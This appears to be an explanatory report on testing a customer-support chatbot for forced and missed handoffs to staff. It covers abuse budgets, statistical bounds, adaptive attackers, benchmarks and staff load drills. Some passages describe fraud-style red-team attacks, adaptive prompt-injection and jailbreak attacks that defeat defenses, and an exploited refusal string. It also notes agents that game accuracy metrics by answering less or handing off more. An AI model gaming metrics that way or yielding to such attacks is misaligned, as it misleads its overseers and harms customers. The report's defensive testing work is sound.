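| Repeated near-duplicates | Whether limits apply to messages, accounts or cases | A shop with ten lost parcels |
| Text arriving through documents | Whether outside text can set off a transfer or a safety flag | An invoice with an ordinary warning about hazardous goods |

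The team will have to write most of the mixed-language tests itself. *J-tau* (2026) notes that τ-bench, a widely used test of support agents, centers on English. An extension to five other languages relied mainly on machine translation, which produced unnatural conversations.

Tests should also combine families of inputs. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) tested agents on simulated users who asked for unavailable services, went off on tangents or sent incomplete messages. GPT-4.1-mini handled each behavior well on its own, but its performance dropped significantly when a user showed two at once.

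In ten of Pai and Xian's tasks, the caller meets every condition except one. For example, a caller might ask for a cash-machine limit $10 above the maximum. The parcel company can write its pairs the same way, as two conversations that differ in a single fact, such as whether the parcel exists. If the system treats both the same way, it isn't using that fact.

They also checked by hand that the simulated caller delivered each attack. Some models with strong safety training often refuse to play a fraudster, which makes the system under test look more secure than it is.

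Before trusting the results, the team should run two dummy systems through the test, one that never escalates and one that always does. The first will have a forced-escalation rate of zero, and the second will have a missed-escalation rate of zero. If either passes the whole test, the test pairs aren't working.

### Before and after a budget

Suppose the parcel company's bot has a calibrated escalation rate of 5% and hands a customer to an employee after three failed messages. The team creates 30 test accounts, which would cost an attacker 10 cents each to open, and has each start ten conversations of random typing. It creates another 30 accounts for small shops, each with ten problems in a week that need an employee.

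The team first runs the test with no limit on handoffs, then with a limit of three per account per week. In a third run, only handoffs that an employee marks as unnecessary count toward the limit. The results below are invented, but they follow from how each rule works.

| Measure | No budget | Every handoff counts | Only needless handoffs count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse conversations that reach an employee | 240 of 300 | 90 of 300 | 90 of 300 |
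| Forced-escalation rate above the 5% baseline | 75 points | 25 points | 25 points |
| Cost of those handoffs | $480 | $180 | $180 |
| Cost amplification | 160 | 60 | 60 |
| Needed handoffs missed | 24 of 300 (8%) | 210 of 300 (70%) | 30 of 300 (10%) |

The first budget cut the cost of abuse by more than half, but it also stopped each shop after three problems. If the test had left out the shops, this budget would have looked like a success. The second version works just as well against abuse and changes little for the shops. The rise from 8% to 10% could easily be due to chance.

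The 25 points depend on how many conversations each abusive account started in the test. Each account got three handoffs in ten conversations, or 30%. If each had started 100 conversations, the same budget would have produced a rate of 3%, which is below the baseline. Once a budget is in place, the number of needless handoffs per account is therefore a better measure than the handoff rate.

The amplification figure of 60 doesn't depend on the number of conversations, as long as every account uses up its budget. Each 10-cent account can waste $6 of staff time. If opening an account required a phone number that cost an attacker $1, amplification would fall to 6.

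### What 300 clean trials prove

Next, the company stops counting random typing as a failed attempt and sends the fixed reply instead. The team repeats the test with 300 new accounts, holding one conversation on each, and none of them reaches an employee.

The true rate could still be above zero. If each conversation has probability p of escalating, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no escalations in 300 trials is

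(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If each trial has probability p of producing an event, the chance of seeing no events in 300 independent trials is (1 − p)^300. This chance falls to 5% when p is 0.00994, so the 95% upper bound on p is about 1%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, gives a shortcut called the rule of three. With no events in n trials, and n above 30, the upper bound is about 3/n. Sixty trials with no events therefore give an upper bound of about 5%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

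*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* describes a formula that also works for other confidence levels, so a test can use a stricter standard. At 99% confidence, 300 trials without an escalation give an upper bound of about 1.5% on the escalation rate. A single escalation in the 300 trials would raise the 95% bound to about 1.6%.

The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for drug trials. If the team spreads its 300 trials over all seven input families, each family gets about 43 trials and a bound of about 7%. A 1% bound for every family takes 2,100 abuse trials and as many legitimate ones, which costs $84 at two cents a conversation.

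The trials also have to be independent. Three hundred copies of one message are closer to one trial than to 300, and so are 300 messages sent in a single chat after the bot has stopped answering. The medical guide's question about how thoroughly events were detected applies here too. A team that watched only the employees' queue would miss random typing that went to the LLM and increased the model bill.

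Even a true handoff rate of 1% may be too high, because someone who sends 10,000 messages a day could force 100 handoffs, at a cost of $200, unless a budget also applies.

### Attackers who adapt

The 1% bound holds only for inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs. An attacker who adapts keeps only the inputs that work, so her later inputs come from a very different distribution.

Suppose one random message in 1,000 forces a handoff. A test of 300 random messages has about a 74% chance of missing every such message. An attacker who tries 5,000 has a 99% chance of finding at least one, and if the bot responds to it consistently, she can keep sending it. Her success rate is then close to 100%, even though the company's bound was correct for the inputs it tested. More random trials would help only a little.

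Published defenses have often had this problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks get past defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks. RerouteGuard, the router defense, also did much worse when attackers could use its internal parameters.

In Pai and Xian's benchmark, some simulated callers fail at first, or reveal something that disqualifies them, and then switch to a request that would have been fine from a new caller. The four agents each resisted between four and nine of the 17 longer attacks of this kind. Their overall scores ranged from about 50% to 64.5%. Small differences between these scores mean little, because each agent attempted each task only once and an LLM judged the transcripts.

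The parcel company can run a separate adaptive test. One tester gets the bot's public documentation, sees how it responds to each message, and has two days to force as many handoffs as possible. The team records how many attempts she needed for the first success and how often the same input worked afterwards. If she finds no input that forces a handoff, the company knows only that someone with her skills couldn't find one in two days, and it has no formula for converting that result into a percentage.

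### What existing tools leave out

Most benchmarks for support agents are better at finding missed escalations than forced ones. The original *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) checks whether the agent gave the required information and left the order or booking database in the correct state. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks, because some tasks require leaving the database unchanged. An agent that transferred every customer would presumably pass many of the same tasks.

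τ-bench does have a useful measure of consistency, written pass^k, which is the chance that an agent succeeds at a task in all k attempts. In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but only about 25% eight times out of eight. The parcel company could run each of its legitimate requests eight times, since a customer who needs an employee should reach one every time.

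Newer benchmarks score transfers more carefully. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026), the judge can mark a conversation as "appropriately transferred" or "appropriately out of scope". The judge has no separate label for a needless transfer, so the parcel company would have to add one. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) counts an ignored request for a person as a failure. It also warns that an agent can get a low rate of invented facts just by answering less or handing off more.

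*VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tests complete voice agents on 100 simulated calls to a credit-card support line. It measures containment, the share of calls resolved without an employee, and treats a refusal or a redirect as the right outcome for some calls. But each scenario covers a single caller, so the benchmark can't show what happens when hundreds of people ask for an employee at once.

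The simulated customers in these benchmarks are also unusually pleasant. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) describes a "benevolence bias", meaning that LLM-based simulators tend to cooperate too much, and *Lost in Simulation* (2026) concludes that such simulators are unreliable stand-ins for people. Replaying real chats with the personal details removed would partly correct this. FraudBench includes hostile callers, but its current release has no matching legitimate requests, so it can't measure how often an agent turns away honest customers.

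Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) framework for evaluating models, can test safety fallbacks. According to AISI's *Fallbacks*, Inspect records which model answered each request and how many fallbacks occurred, including requests that sticky routing sent straight to the weaker model. Its fallback option works only on Anthropic's API, and only a safety classifier can trigger it, so the option can't test a router, a cascade or a human queue.

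By default, Inspect scores a refusal as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so the team should turn on the setting that reports refusals as errors. When a fallback model answers, Inspect's cost estimate also omits some blocked attempts that Anthropic charges for, so a test could cost more than its spending limit.

The usual reference for costs is the list of top ten risks for LLM applications from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* covers denial-of-wallet attacks and recommends quotas, timeouts, limits on queued actions and a design that keeps part of the service running under heavy load. OWASP (2026) released a new edition in August. The entry rose from tenth place to sixth, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), and now emphasizes attackers who trigger expensive computation at little cost to themselves. It calls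 for spending caps and token-based limits because counting requests isn't enough.

That advice is useful for the first row of the parcel company's map. But the 2025 entry covers only computing and money, and it lists weaknesses and remedies without a test procedure or pass mark. A token limit wouldn't detect a handoff that takes ten minutes of an employee's time, because the handoff uses very few tokens.

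### Load drills with staff

A staging copy with an unwatched queue can't show how employees cope under pressure. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute wrote for Australia's industry department, has the best available advice on this. It recommends setting a maximum sustainable workload for each reviewer and tracking figures such as the age of the queue, the time spent on each case and how often reviewers overrule the AI. If the load exceeds the limit, the system should slow down, pause less important work or bring in more reviewers.

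They also recommend seeding the queue with cases that contain known mistakes and counting how many the reviewers catch. At the parcel company, a seeded case might be an LLM's draft reply that promises a refund the customer isn't owed. Suppose employees catch 36 of 40 such drafts when they have plenty of time, but only 26 of 40 similar drafts during a drill. Measuring the queue's waiting time alone wouldn't reveal this drop in the detection rate from 90% to 65%.

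To plan a drill, the team can predict the backlog with a simple rule, similar to one in *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026):

new backlog = old backlog + cases that arrive − cases that staff finish

Suppose ten employees can finish 100 cases an hour, and the test queue starts with no backlog and receives 85 recorded cases an hour. If the team adds 30 forced cases an hour for one hour, the backlog grows to 15. Once the forced cases stop, the employees can finish 15 more cases an hour than arrive, so they should clear the backlog in about an hour. If it takes three hours, the employees were working more slowly than the company assumed, or the forced cases took longer than ordinary ones.

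The company shouldn't apply the waiting times from a small drill directly to the full team. The queue formula used earlier gives an average wait of 2.1 minutes for ten employees working at 85% of capacity, but 0.8 minutes for 20 employees at the same percentage. The drill should also include the overload controls, such as callbacks and the separate queue for urgent cases, because the company will depend on them.

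Employees should know beforehand that the company runs drills and plants some cases, but not which ones. If they suspect that the company will use the results against them, they may look for planted mistakes instead of working normally.

Reid and colleagues' framework is mainly about AI agents interacting with each other, so its reviewers check the agents' work. It doesn't cover customers who deliberately create work for those reviewers, and it leaves each organization to choose its own limits. Seeded errors test whether employees catch mistakes sent to them, but can't identify customers who never reached an employee.

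### Monitoring after launch

The company should chart each route's use against its cap and repeat a smaller version of the test every week. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) suggests tracking how often an agent declines to act, because a high rate can mean missing tools, gaps in its documents or unclear policies. A sudden rise could therefore come from a badly written help article, so the team should read some of the conversations before blaming an attacker.

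Missed escalations don't appear in the queue, so finding them requires reading conversations that weren't escalated. Suppose the company hands over 500 of its 10,000 weekly conversations to a person. An employee reads a random 100 of the other 9,500 and finds four in which the customer needed a person. That suggests about 380 missed customers a week, though the sample is small and the number could be anywhere from about 100 to 940. If all 500 handoffs were necessary, the company missed about 380 of the 880 customers who needed one, or 43%, which is a serious failure even though the rate in the sample was only 4%.

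Late handoffs also do harm. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, in which employees could take over chats from an AI agent. When they took over for technical reasons, customers' ratings were statistically indistinguishable from those for chats that people handled throughout. When the system escalated because the customer was already frustrated, employees were much less able to repair the damage. The company should therefore record whether a handoff happens and how many messages the customer sends before it.

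The full test needs to be repeated whenever the model changes, because models differ in when they escalate. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) told eight LLMs how accurate a prediction was likely to be and asked whether to act on it or escalate. They estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. It was 91% for GPT-5-nano and 53% for the larger GPT-5-mini. In the Qwen3.5 family, the larger model had the higher figure, 81% compared with 56%.

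At the parcel company, where an error costs $10 and a handoff $2, the model should hand over a case when its answer is less than 80% likely to be right. If the company replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini and kept the same instructions, it could go from handing over too many cases to too few. Telling GPT-5-mini what errors and escalations cost raised its share of correct decisions from 65% to 76%, and more reasoning raised it to 87%. The smaller Qwen model hardly improved until it had both the cost information and more reasoning.

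### Test inputs that do nothing in production

Attackers can exploit a test input if it also works on the live system, as Anthropic's documented refusal string did. The parcel company can avoid this by putting test commands that force a handoff or a refusal in a separate field of the request, outside the text, and signing them with a key that only the staging copy accepts. Someone who learns a command then can't trigger it by pasting it into a web page or a complaint. The key should also expire, and the team should send every test command to the live system once to confirm that nothing happens.

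Inputs that testers discover exploit a real weakness and will work in production until the company fixes it. The team should store them as carefully as passwords and try them only on the staging copy. Pai and Xian's benchmark uses fictional customers and leaves out live credentials, real banks' controls and production systems. Pai and Xian also recommend keeping some tests hidden, since models may learn from published ones.

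Tests of a provider's safety classifiers need extra care because the requests reach the provider's live service even when they are sent from a staging copy. OpenAI, for example, can cut off a whole organization if it can't tell that organization's users apart. The company running the test should ask the provider first and use a separate account, or simulate the provider's refusal with a stored response.

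The team also has to keep its test traffic out of the data it uses to set thresholds. Suppose 300 nonsense conversations are mixed in with 10,000 ordinary ones and get the lowest confidence scores. If an engineer sets the threshold to escalate the lowest 5%, 300 of the 515 escalated conversations would be nonsense. Only about 2% of ordinary conversations would escalate, and more than half of the customers the 5% rate was meant to help would be missed.
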